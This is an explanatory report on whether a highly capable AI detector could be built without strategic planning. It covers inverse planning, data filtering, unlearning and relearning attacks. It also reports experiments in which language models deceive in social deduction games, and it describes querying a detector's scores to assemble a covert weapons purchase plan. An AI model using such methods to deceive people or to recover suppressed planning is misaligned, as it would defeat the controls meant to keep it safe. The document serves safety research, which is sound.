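# Suppressing strategic planning in a highly capable AI

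## What would it mean for a highly capable AI to lack strategic planning?

Strategic planning means choosing present actions for their predicted effects many steps later, taking into account how other agents will respond. AI safety researchers have asked whether developers could build a system that matches or exceeds experts at one kind of work but lacks this ability. Much of the worry about losing control of AI concerns systems that pursue a goal over a long period, hide what they are doing and prepare for attempts to stop them, which a system that cannot plan would be unable to do however much it knows.

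Such a system is best suited to detection, where it recognises and reports dangerous activity but does not act against it. For example, it could check laboratory orders, computer code and network logs for signs that someone is secretly building a weapon or a powerful AI. It might find that three small companies at one address have each bought part of the same production line, and that a fourth has rented far more computing power than its business needs. It would then report its evidence and its degree of confidence to human investigators, who would decide what to do. The system has to be very capable because people who run covert projects try to make them look ordinary. It would also see more secrets than any human official, which is a strong reason to want it incapable of using them in a scheme of its own.

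*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to make an AI less dangerous: narrow its knowledge, restrict its actions, or ensure that it can plan only over a short horizon. Narrow knowledge would not suit the detector, whose work requires chemistry, accounting and programming at once. Its actions are easy to restrict (it can only write reports), but a capable planner could still word those reports to steer the people who read them. The remaining option is to limit its planning.

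### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of a powerful AI watchman predates today's language models. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance networks, that would hold dangerous technology in check while humanity worked out how to build something better. He argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that destruction keeps getting easier to cause, that humans are losing the ability to monitor it all, and that a watchman is much easier to build than a superintelligence that is certain to be benevolent. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), an academic paper, developed the idea further. The "singularity" is the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence.

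Goertzel's Nanny would plan strategically. His specification gives it explicit goals, a mechanism that calculates which actions best serve them, and control of a huge force of robots. Its tasks include abolishing disease and scarcity, blocking technologies that threaten its mission, and handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It is restrained only by its goals, which include strong inhibitions against rewriting them, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against acts that most people would oppose. If those goals are wrong, a superhuman planner will be pursuing them. Goertzel admitted that specifying them is "a tough problem, without a perfect solution". According to the online encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly superintelligence.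 The Nanny was meant to give people more time to solve those same problems.

A later paper, *Narrow AI Nanny*, keeps the surveillance but objects that Goertzel's machine is still superintelligent and hard to control. It proposes a global surveillance state that runs on narrow AI, meaning systems competent in a limited domain. This is the closest precedent for the detector, but it goes much further. Its "AI police" would stop suspects as well as identify them, and its plan starts with the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else.

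In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler supplied the technical half of the idea. He argued that very advanced AI could take the form of services that each perform a bounded task and then stop. A translation service, for example, might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but if its developers optimise it for both quality and efficiency, it will use its computation only for translating. In his view, even superhuman knowledge of the world need not lead to strategic behaviour. The same argument applies to the detector. Drexler also expected people to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because quality matters more than speed in strategy, unlike in much of tactics, and so little is lost if a machine suggests options and a human chooses.

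Drexler's argument rests on engineering practice. He ran no experiment on whether a highly trained service stays free of planning, and he listed the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour for further study. Industry has since moved toward agents. Bengio and colleagues describe the leading companies as focused on generalist agents, which plan and act across almost every task humans perform. The easiest way to build a detector today would be to start from a model that already plans.

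### Planning and four things that resemble it

A system's *horizon* is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which it takes the effects of its actions into account. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) measure a task's horizon as the fewest actions an ideal agent would need to finish it. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight, from the first search to the checkout. The task's horizon is still eight if an agent makes mistakes and takes fifty actions.

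*Long-horizon agency* is the ability and tendency to pursue a goal through many connected actions. The connections matter. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. METR treats a search for needles in a ten-million-word haystack the same way, because many workers could divide it between them. Much of the detector's work resembles that search.

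A system can also read a large amount of text without having a long horizon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates the horizon of a task from a model's context (how much text it can take in at once) and from a system's long-term memory. To compare two years of purchase orders, the detector needs plenty of context and perhaps some memory, but its only action may still be to deliver a verdict.

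A model may know in detail how smugglers split a purchase between front companies without ever having arranged such a purchase. A model used to detect weapons programmes needs this kind of knowledge most, so a technique that deletes facts about those programmes could make it useless as a detector without reducing its ability to plan. Bengio and colleagues hold that a system can model agents scientifically without being one, but how far that holds for detecting plans is a separate question.

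**Reasoning through one question.** To judge whether a list of equipment fits a vaccine plant, a model might chain twenty inferences. None of them is an action, so the world doesn't change between them and nobody responds. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a test of this ability by itself in GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. It roughly estimates that Astra succeeds half the time on problems that take a person 15 to 40 minutes.

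However, general reasoning can also produce strategic plans. Suppose someone asks which purchases today would let a group finish a weapon next year without attracting notice. Answering requires inferences about actions, their delayed effects and other people's reactions, and together these inferences amount to a strategic plan. Anyone who hopes to suppress planning while keeping general reasoning intact has to explain what would stop the AI from using that reasoning to answer such a question.

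The detector may look ahead a little, for example by opening one log before another because of what the first could reveal. That is planning over two or three steps, and it differs from strategic planning only in degree. The degree can shift easily. If every step succeeds with probability *p* and one failure ruins the task, then a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ, which falls to one half at *n* = ln(0.5)/ln(*p*). That is about 69 steps when *p* = 0.99 and about 693 when *p* = 0.999. Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth, an improvement the detector's builders would want, therefore makes feasible tasks about ten times longer, even if nobody trains the system to plan.

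Real agents are less regular, since they recover from some mistakes and repeat others. Wang and colleagues analysed more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models, which newer models have since overtaken, and found that errors of planning and memory came to dominate as tasks grew longer. This is somewhat encouraging for suppressing strategic planning, because long tasks seem to draw on something beyond accuracy at each step, which it might be possible to leave out.

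The ability to plan is distinct from the wish to pursue goals. A chess program looks many moves ahead and allows for its opponent's replies, yet it has no aims beyond the board. A model with no settled aims of its own could still plan expertly toward any goal in its instructions. Researchers call what a system can do when pushed its *capability* and what it tends to do its *propensity*. Goertzel wanted to govern the propensity of a machine with full capability. Suppressing strategic planning is a more demanding project, which lowers the capability itself so that the system can't plan strategically even if it acquires a bad goal, is stolen or receives a strange input.

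### How long a task current models complete

The standard measure is METR's *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time people take. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the AI works on it. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

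GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update METR published in November 2026, uses longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the technology writer Hamza Faisal (2026) gives the update's main figures, which he takes from a report in The Information. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Going from a little over two hours to forty takes about four doublings, or a little over fourteen months at that rate, which is close to the fifteen months between GPT-5's release and METR's update.

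Two analyses question how literally to take "a work week". *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausibly sized systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

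Part of the gap comes from the kind of task. METR's older suite consists of self-contained jobs that a computer can check against clear criteria, and real work is seldom like that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from the group's work, and none met the group's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

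These numbers measure long-horizon agency better than they measure strategy. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault but no opponent is working against the model. A covert scheme has to survive people who are looking for it, and a software time horizon does not measure that. Still, a model that can sustain a week's work can already hold on to a goal, keep track of what it has tried and adjust after a setback, which is much of what a scheme would need. A developer who wants to suppress planning in such a model would have to remove all of those abilities.

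### Where the abilities come from, and where each technique acts

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Developers do not write a separate planning component that they could later remove. Unless someone finds otherwise, any planning a model does is spread through the same weights it uses for everything else.

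*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict a huge body of text or other data, piece by piece. Predicting the next page of a military history or a thriller is easier if the model can work out what the general or the thief intends, so it learns something about planning even though nobody set out to teach it that.

In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to the reward. If the reward comes only at the end of a long task, training strengthens each useful early step for its effect much later. This is the most direct way to train long-horizon behaviour. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics, which may be why Newsroom America describes gains in those fields and weakness in judgment.

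*Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a much smaller dataset, such as a few thousand laboratory orders with an expert's verdict on each. *Distillation* trains a second model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. For example, a large general model could label millions of logs, and a smaller student could learn from the labels alone.

Each technique for suppressing planning takes hold at a particular point in this process.

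| Technique | When it acts | What developers do | Result they hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Before pretraining | Drop material that teaches planning | Planning never learned |
| Narrow training from scratch | In place of general pretraining | Train on detection examples alone | Planning never learned |
| Myopic objective | During training | Reward only the immediate result of each action | Long plans never rewarded |
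| Unlearning | After training | Change the weights so that planning is lost and the rest kept | Planning removed |
| Distillation into a specialist | When training a new student | Copy only the teacher's detection outputs | Planning never passed on |
| Fine-tuning to decline | After training | Teach the model to refuse requests for plans | Planning hidden |

Part of a working system lies outside the model's weights. A *scaffold* is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding in the research they survey that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. They list as an open problem how much long-horizon ability comes from the model and how much from the software around it. A model tested by itself could therefore show almost no planning, yet plan quite well once connected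 to a scaffold.

### Never learned, removed or hidden

Two models might both fail a test of planning, one because it never learned to plan and the other because a small amount of later training hides an ability it still has. The first could be far safer, but ordinary testing cannot distinguish them because both give the same poor answers.

Hidden planning takes less effort to bring back than planning that has been removed. To measure that effort, researchers use a *relearning test*, in which they fine-tune the model on the unwanted material and record how fast the ability returns. The best comparison is a *never-exposed model*, trained from scratch without that material. Suppose the never-exposed model needs 10,000 examples to reach a certain level of planning. If the treated model gets there after 50, its planning was only hidden. If it also needs about 10,000, the treatment has removed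 the ability in the sense that matters for safety, which is that an attacker has nothing useful left to build on. Results can also fall in between, and a treatment may resist one method of recovery but not another.

Drexler favoured systems that never learn strategy. He argued in 2019 that developers could optimise a general learning system for compactness, which would remove problematic information and competencies, and then build further abilities on that base. For the detector, this would mean starting with a learner that knows nothing about strategy and then adding chemistry, code and finance.

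Researchers can make all of these comparisons when the target is factual knowledge. They assemble a *forget set*, examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, examples of what it should keep. For knowledge about a particular virus, the forget set might be a collection of virology papers. Most experiments on removal have dealt with knowledge of this kind. Planning is harder to isolate because examples of it appear throughout novels, business news, chess columns, recipes that begin the night before, and the histories of covert programmes that the detector also needs. To train a model that was never exposed to planning, a researcher would have to decide whether each document counts as exposure.

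## Can a system recognise other agents' plans without being able to plan?

A detector needs to learn from the histories of covert programmes, which are full of plans. Before suppressing planning, a developer should know how much of it detection uses, which varies across the three parts of the job. The first is matching, which means comparing an order, a payment or a file with patterns already described. The second is inferring a hidden plan from scattered actions that each look harmless. The third is investigating, which means choosing what to examine next.

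Matching requires no planning. When a laboratory orders DNA from a listed virus, or a payment goes to a sanctioned company, the system compares the input with stored examples, or with features it has learned from them, and returns a score. It doesn't have to represent a future state of the world or an action of its own. But it finds only what resembles earlier cases, and people hiding a project can read the same lists. A system that learns features can also learn irrelevant ones. *Reva* (2026), which presents a fast detector of software flaws, notes that such detectors can exploit accidental features of their training data, such as code metrics unrelated to the flaw.

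### Working backwards from actions to a goal

The standard account of plan inference comes from cognitive science. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand one another by running planning in reverse. A planner starts with a goal and works out actions. An observer starts with the actions, assumes that the other person plans more or less rationally given what they believe, and works out the goal by Bayes' rule:

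P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer sees the actions. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that someone with that goal would act this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer computes the product for every possible goal and divides each product by their sum.

Suppose that 1% of the companies in an industry are running a covert project and the other 99% do ordinary research. One company makes a set of purchases that has probability 0.2 under a covert project and 0.001 under ordinary research. Multiplying each probability by the matching share of companies gives 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 for a covert project and 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 for ordinary research. Dividing the first by their sum gives about 0.67, so the purchases raise the probability that this company is running a covert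 project from 1% to about 67%.

An analyst can estimate the 0.001 for ordinary laboratories by counting, because thousands of them leave purchase records. Counting doesn't work for the 0.2 for covert projects, because few are known and the next one will try not to look like them. The analyst has to work out what a group with that goal would need, in what sequence, and whether it would split its purchases because it expects someone to check them. Splitting purchases for that reason is strategic planning in the full sense, since the group is allowing for the detector's response. If the true figure is 0.02 rather than 0.2, the probability of a covert project is only 17%.

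Formal versions of the theory contain an explicit planner. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the probability that an agent takes action *a* is, leaving its beliefs aside,

P(*a* | goal) = exp(−β*Q*(*a*)) / Σ exp(−β*Q*(*a*′))

where *Q*(*a*) is the estimated cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after taking *a*, the sum runs over all available actions, and β determines how reliably the agent picks the cheaper option. Say that buying through a front company leaves a cost of 5 and buying openly leaves a cost of 7, because an inspection becomes likely. With β = 1, the group uses the front company with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 88%. The arithmetic is trivial once the 5 and the 7 are known, but to get them something has to work out the rest of the plan from each starting point.

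It also has to do so for every goal under consideration. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes this as an implausible burden on an observer who assumes that everyone acts optimally. Its method assumes instead that agents piece together partial plans and sometimes fail, which lets it infer goals even from attempts that go irreversibly wrong. That reduces the planning the observer must do but doesn't eliminate it, because the method still models each agent as a program containing general planning algorithms. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) calls the formula a widely used choice that can account for unsystematic departures from optimal behaviour. The formula would therefore miss a systematic error, such as that of a group that always overrates secrecy.

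### Running the recogniser forwards

The owner of such a system would have little trouble getting plans out of it. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) defines goal recognition almost as it defines planning, but with a set of possible goals instead of one and a sequence of observed actions added. If the owner specifies a single goal and removes the observations, the result is a planning problem, which the system already has the software to solve. In the purchasing example, the owner would set the covert project as the goal and take the cheapest action at each step. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used one model both to infer an agent's goal and to predict what the agent would do in new situations.

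*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) takes the reversal further by choosing actions that will lead an observer who uses inverse planning to infer a particular goal. It uses this method to produce animations in which viewers can tell what the characters intend. But a group could use the same calculation to disguise a weapons programme as vaccine research, by searching for purchases that serve its real goal while keeping the probability an observer would assign to vaccine research high. The animated characters have only a handful of possible goals in a small simulated world, so applying the method to a real weapons programme would require a far richer model of the world.

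A developer might try to avoid this by training a recogniser from examples, with no planner inside. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* (2023) contrasts systems that reason over a handcrafted description of possible actions with classifiers that learn to predict the goal directly from data. A classifier has no explicit planner that its owner could use to make plans, but it usually needs a lot of training data, and there is very little for covert programmes.

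A system that learns from data may also contain something like a plan. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) describes GRAQL, a system that learns how valuable each action is for reaching each possible goal, then compares those values with what it observes. Always choosing the most valuable action for a goal amounts to following a policy for achieving it. A network might also develop look-ahead without its developers intending it, as researchers have found in networks that play chess.

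Even a classifier with no look-ahead could help someone plan if they could query it freely. Suppose a weapons project involves ten purchases, each chosen from 1,000 items. There are 10³⁰ possible lists, far too many to try, but a detector that gives early warning can score incomplete ones. A simple program could therefore build a list one purchase at a time, keeping the highest-scoring item at each step, and finish after 10,000 queries. The plan might be poor, because a list can look typical of a weapons project without leading to a successful one, and the highest-scoring first purchase may not belong to the best list. Still, the earlier a detector can recognise a scheme, the more someone can learn from its scores about how to carry it out.

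An older design keeps the planning out of the detector. According to *Leveraging Planning Landmarks for Hybrid Online Goal Recognition* (2023), early recognition systems relied on complete libraries of plans, and researchers only later started running a planner for each possible goal. Human experts could write such a library, or a separate planner in a secure laboratory could generate it, and the detector would only compare observed actions with the entries. It would miss any scheme that wasn't in the library.

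### Does skill at detecting deception come with skill at deceiving?

Some people argue that recognising and producing are separate skills, even when they draw on the same knowledge. Deception is a good test case because researchers can score both deceiving and detecting deception. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, repeats an argument from psychology that a deceiver has to make another person's false belief a sub-goal in their own strategic planning. A detector has to understand that someone else might have such a sub-goal, but doesn't need to have one itself.

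In people, skill at lying and skill at detecting lies seem to be loosely linked. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) describes an experiment in which 51 people in small groups took turns giving a true or false opinion while the others judged whether it was a lie. Better judges told lies that were harder to detect (a correlation of 0.35 in magnitude), and neither skill was correlated with IQ or empathy. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 75 people and found a correlation of 0.47. The earlier paper tentatively suggests that practice gives people an implicit model of deception, which they can use both to lie and to detect lies. If an AI also used one such model for both, a developer who removed it to prevent lying would damage detection as well.

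The correlations of 0.35 and 0.47 are probably too weak to support strong conclusions, because they mean that one skill accounts for only 12% and 22% of the variation in the other.

The evidence for the link is also inconsistent. Two earlier studies that used recordings instead of live interaction found no link, and *Dark personality traits are associated with poorer lie detection among incarcerated individuals* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a Romanian experiment that found it in 60 members of the public but not in 80 prisoners. The judges in the 2015 experiment were right only 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing, so the result provides little evidence about expert detectors.

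Language models show a wider gap between the skills. In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play a text version of the game, in which two impostors secretly kill five crewmates, who try to vote them out. Over 2,054 games, each model earned separate ratings as impostor and crewmate. Models trained to reason at length, such as DeepSeek R1, were much better impostors than the others, while smaller models without that training were about as good at detection as the leading ones. However, the crewmate rating doesn't measure detection alone, because crewmates can also win by finishing their chores. Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026), in *LieCraft*, add that strategy guides for familiar games are common online, so a model may do well by remembering them.

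*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) found a similar imbalance in 100 games of Werewolf, where the deceivers won 70 games and the villagers 10. Players judged one another's honesty with 52% accuracy. But speakers labelled their own statements for deception, and ordinary villagers, who have nothing to hide, labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive. Labels like these would lower any detector's measured accuracy.

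In both games, models became good at deceiving without becoming good at detecting deception. A safe detector needs the opposite, and *Carrot-Parsnip*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a small example of it. Five inexpensive models played a game in which four players try to identify a fifth who is hiding their role. Grok 4.1 Fast was much better than the others at finding the deceiver but not clearly better at being one. To check that Grok players weren't just voting out whoever sounded different, the author had four of them play with one copy of Claude Haiku 3. They eliminated Haiku in 23 of 50 games when it was the deceiver and in 5 of 50 when it was honest.

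Grok's advantage disappeared against a stronger opponent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won all ten of its games as the deceiver against Grok, but only five of nine against another copy of itself. The author concludes that a detector has to be close to the deceiver in intelligence. On this evidence, a developer could perhaps build a good detector without giving it practice at deceiving, but not without the general ability that makes a model good at both deceiving and detecting deception.

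Golechha and Garriga-Alonso also built a detector far too simple to deceive anyone. They trained logistic regression, a formula that weighs a list of numbers and returns a probability, on a language model's internal activity as it gave honest and dishonest answers. When they applied the formula to the game, a randomly chosen deceptive move scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 99% of the time. This method might work well for monitoring another AI, but it can't detect a company hiding a weapons project, because it requires access to the deceiver's internal activity.

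### Choosing what to examine next

The discussion so far has assumed that the detector already has the evidence, but in a real case someone has to decide which records to open. Research on software vulnerabilities, the flaws that let attackers into a program, shows most clearly what this decision adds to the task. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) explains that a classifier labels a fixed piece of code, whereas an agent forms a hypothesis, searches files or runs tests to check it, and revises the hypothesis based on the results.

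An agent has scored far higher on one security benchmark than a model labelling code did on another, but the comparison is unfair because the agent used a model that is years newer and the tasks differ. *Reva* cites a test on PrimeVul, a benchmark that pairs flawed functions with their repaired versions, in which GPT-4 labelled both versions correctly in only 12.9% of pairs. Tossing a coin for each version would get 25%. The agent Claude Code, running the model GLM-5.3, succeeds on 84.5% of the tasks in the other benchmark, CyberGym. CyberGym asks agents to reproduce known flaws, so it tests production as well as recognition, because proving that a flaw is real is a step towards attacking it.

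Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *ChainVul*. They assembled 1,000 real vulnerabilities and identified the code needed to understand each one. In about 60% of cases, this included code outside the functions that programmers changed to fix the flaw. For those cases, showing a model the extra code raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms, by 7.5% to 13.0%.

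Agents that explored the whole codebase found most of this code without help. In a sample of 100 flaws, they had looked at 95.6% of the key statements for the flaws they caught and 87.2% for those they missed. So in most misses, the agent had probably read the evidence but misjudged it.

Sun and colleagues then gave the same relevant code to an agent and to a plain model answering in one pass. Working in steps helped the weaker model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raising its F1 score by 11.7% and its rate of judging both versions correctly by 15.0%. It didn't help the stronger GPT-5.5, whose scores fell by 0.5% to 1.4%. A strong enough model with the right evidence seems to gain nothing from acting as an agent, which would help anyone who wants a detector that only delivers verdicts. However, Sun and colleagues selected the relevant code by analysing flaws they already knew about. Nobody can do that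 for a flaw or a weapons project that hasn't been found yet, so a person or system would still have to search for the evidence.

The search may need only modest planning. *MetaVul* (2026) reports that a single agent in a well-designed scaffold beat multi-agent systems when all of them used GPT-4o. *Reva* replaces the agent with ordinary software that loads the key context in advance. The model then processes this context once, and a small classifier computes a risk score from the model's internal activity.

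Code also doesn't change when it is read, but a question to a supplier may warn a smuggler, who can then destroy records or change suppliers. Deciding the order of such questions takes strategic planning, which could be reserved for human investigators.

### What a detector can do without

Developers can remove a system's long-horizon agency with almost no loss in its ability to do matching or to judge evidence that others have collected. They can probably also leave out practice at deceiving, although the evidence for that comes from party games between fairly weak models.

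Limiting the detector to one step of look-ahead would weaken it more. Suppose 90% of covert projects and 30% of ordinary laboratories rent a second site. For the company with a 67% probability of running a covert project, finding a second site in the lease records would raise that probability to 86%, and finding none would lower it to 22%. The detector can make this calculation for every available record, request the most informative one, and repeat the process when it arrives. It would overlook records that are useful only in combination, such as an encrypted file and a password stored somewhere else. People could find some of these combinations, but more slowly.

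Removing the ability to model how a planner would act would weaken the detector most. It would still recognise known patterns and the schemes in its library, but it would miss new schemes, and catching those is the main reason for making it so capable. A developer who wants to catch them has to keep the ability to judge how well an action serves somebody's goal, and can try to remove only the search that turns such judgements into a complete plan. Alternatively, the developer can leave the predictor intact and keep it separate from anything that acts.

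## Can planning be kept out by filtering the pretraining data?

A developer can first act against planning by filtering the text a model learns from. Researchers have had some success filtering out facts about weapons and medicine, but planning is harder to filter out because a model might learn it from almost any kind of document.

### How a filter works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce a language model ignorant of the biology behind weapons. They used another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to list the key terms in 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Ordinary software then searched the whole pretraining collection for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained too few of them to need further checks and were kept. The rest could go on to a classifier, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled examples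 to distinguish, for example, a paper on making a virus more infectious from a news report about a hospital outbreak. The filter removed any document that scored above a chosen threshold.

A pretraining collection holds hundreds of millions of documents, but because of the word search, the classifier had to process only about a twelfth of them. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

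The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The strictest filter dropped every document the word search caught, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage, which focused on high-quality and specialised text. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped 4.96% of that stage's documents.

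O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice biology test that stands in for real weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and worse than the unfiltered model on the ordinary multiple-choice questions. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

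The team then attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on the removed subject for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had received safeguards only after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those later safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

Ten thousand steps is still a small obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse this filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main difficulty to be getting the dataset, because the documents and questions behind WMDP cost over $200,000 to assemble. That difficulty would not protect a filter for planning, because any library has many examples of planning.

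The filter failed completely in one test. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each. The filtered models answered well, using facts from the abstracts that they had never learned in training.

Filtering a detector's training data would not keep plans away from it, because it routinely reads other people's plans as input. That input might include a smuggler's seized instructions or a long chain of emails about which port to avoid. But reading a plan may not be enough to teach a model to plan. Although a passage that states a fact gives a model enough to answer a question about that fact, one good plan doesn't show how to make another.

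### Finer filters, and how they leak

Dropping whole documents is imprecise, because a mostly harmless page can contain a harmful paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring subject of biology, and trained a classifier to flag medical words and phrases. In one version, the model still receives the flagged tokens as input but isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a blank placeholder replaces them.

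Rathi and Radford express the result as a *compute slowdown*, working out how much computation an unfiltered model would need to match a filtered model's performance on medical text. For their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, an unfiltered model needed 1/7,000 of the computation when the filter had replaced medical tokens with blanks, and about 1/30 when it had dropped whole documents. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology, but no worse in other subjects.

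These results depend heavily on accurate labels. Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random and found that even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Their best classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but this also removes more useful text and lowers the model's performance in all areas.

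The slowdown grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering in very capable systems. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar trend in protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins much as other language models predict words. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights with and without viral proteins. The unfiltered models improved faster with size, so the gap between them and the filtered models widened.

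But the filtered models also got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, gaining 36% as much as the unfiltered models, though with a wide margin of error (13% to 60%). Their training data contained no viral proteins, so they presumably applied what they had learned from other proteins. A model could likewise learn part of planning from documents that no filter would be designed to remove. That part would probably be larger than it was for viral proteins, since nearly all of those documents involve cause and effect.

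Anthropic has tried filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

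In that experiment, the team compared six ways of spotting harmful documents, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written instructions, did best on a set of test documents. But when the team added it as a second check behind a smaller classifier, the trained model's score on weapons questions rose slightly instead of falling. This was probably because a language model had written the test documents, and real web pages look different. A developer filtering for planning could easily make the same mistake, because there is no agreed collection of labelled plans to test a classifier on.

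The documents that a filter drops can also serve as negative examples. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents and then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. For a model with about a billion weights, an attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to restore normal performance on such papers, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

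The method did some damage to biology, though far less than to medicine. For planning, the neighbouring subject is general reasoning. A document that contains a plan also contains grammar and history, or working code, and training a model to predict all of that badly could do much wider damage. (A related approach confines the unwanted knowledge to a few weights that developers can delete later.)

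### Is planning more like a fact or a habit?

Filtering has worked much less well for toxic language than for facts. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web text for harmfulness and trained a 1.7-billion-weight model only on the documents with the safest score. They gave it the usual safety training, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The model then complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for a model trained on all the documents.

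Adding harmful material worked better, as long as the researchers rewrote it first. Compliance fell to 20.0% when the training data included explanations of why the material was harmful, examples of refusals, and moral lessons. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) mixed toxic posts from the forum 4chan into clean web text without rewriting them, in amounts from zero to 25%. Models trained on more 4chan text were better at recognising toxic text. Up to a point they also produced more of it, but this was easier to correct. The researchers steered the models by shifting their internal activity away from toxicity during text generation. Weak steering brought the model with 10% 4chan text down to 16.25 on a 100-point toxicity scale. The strongest steering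 brought the clean model down to only 19.82 and did more damage to its general language ability.

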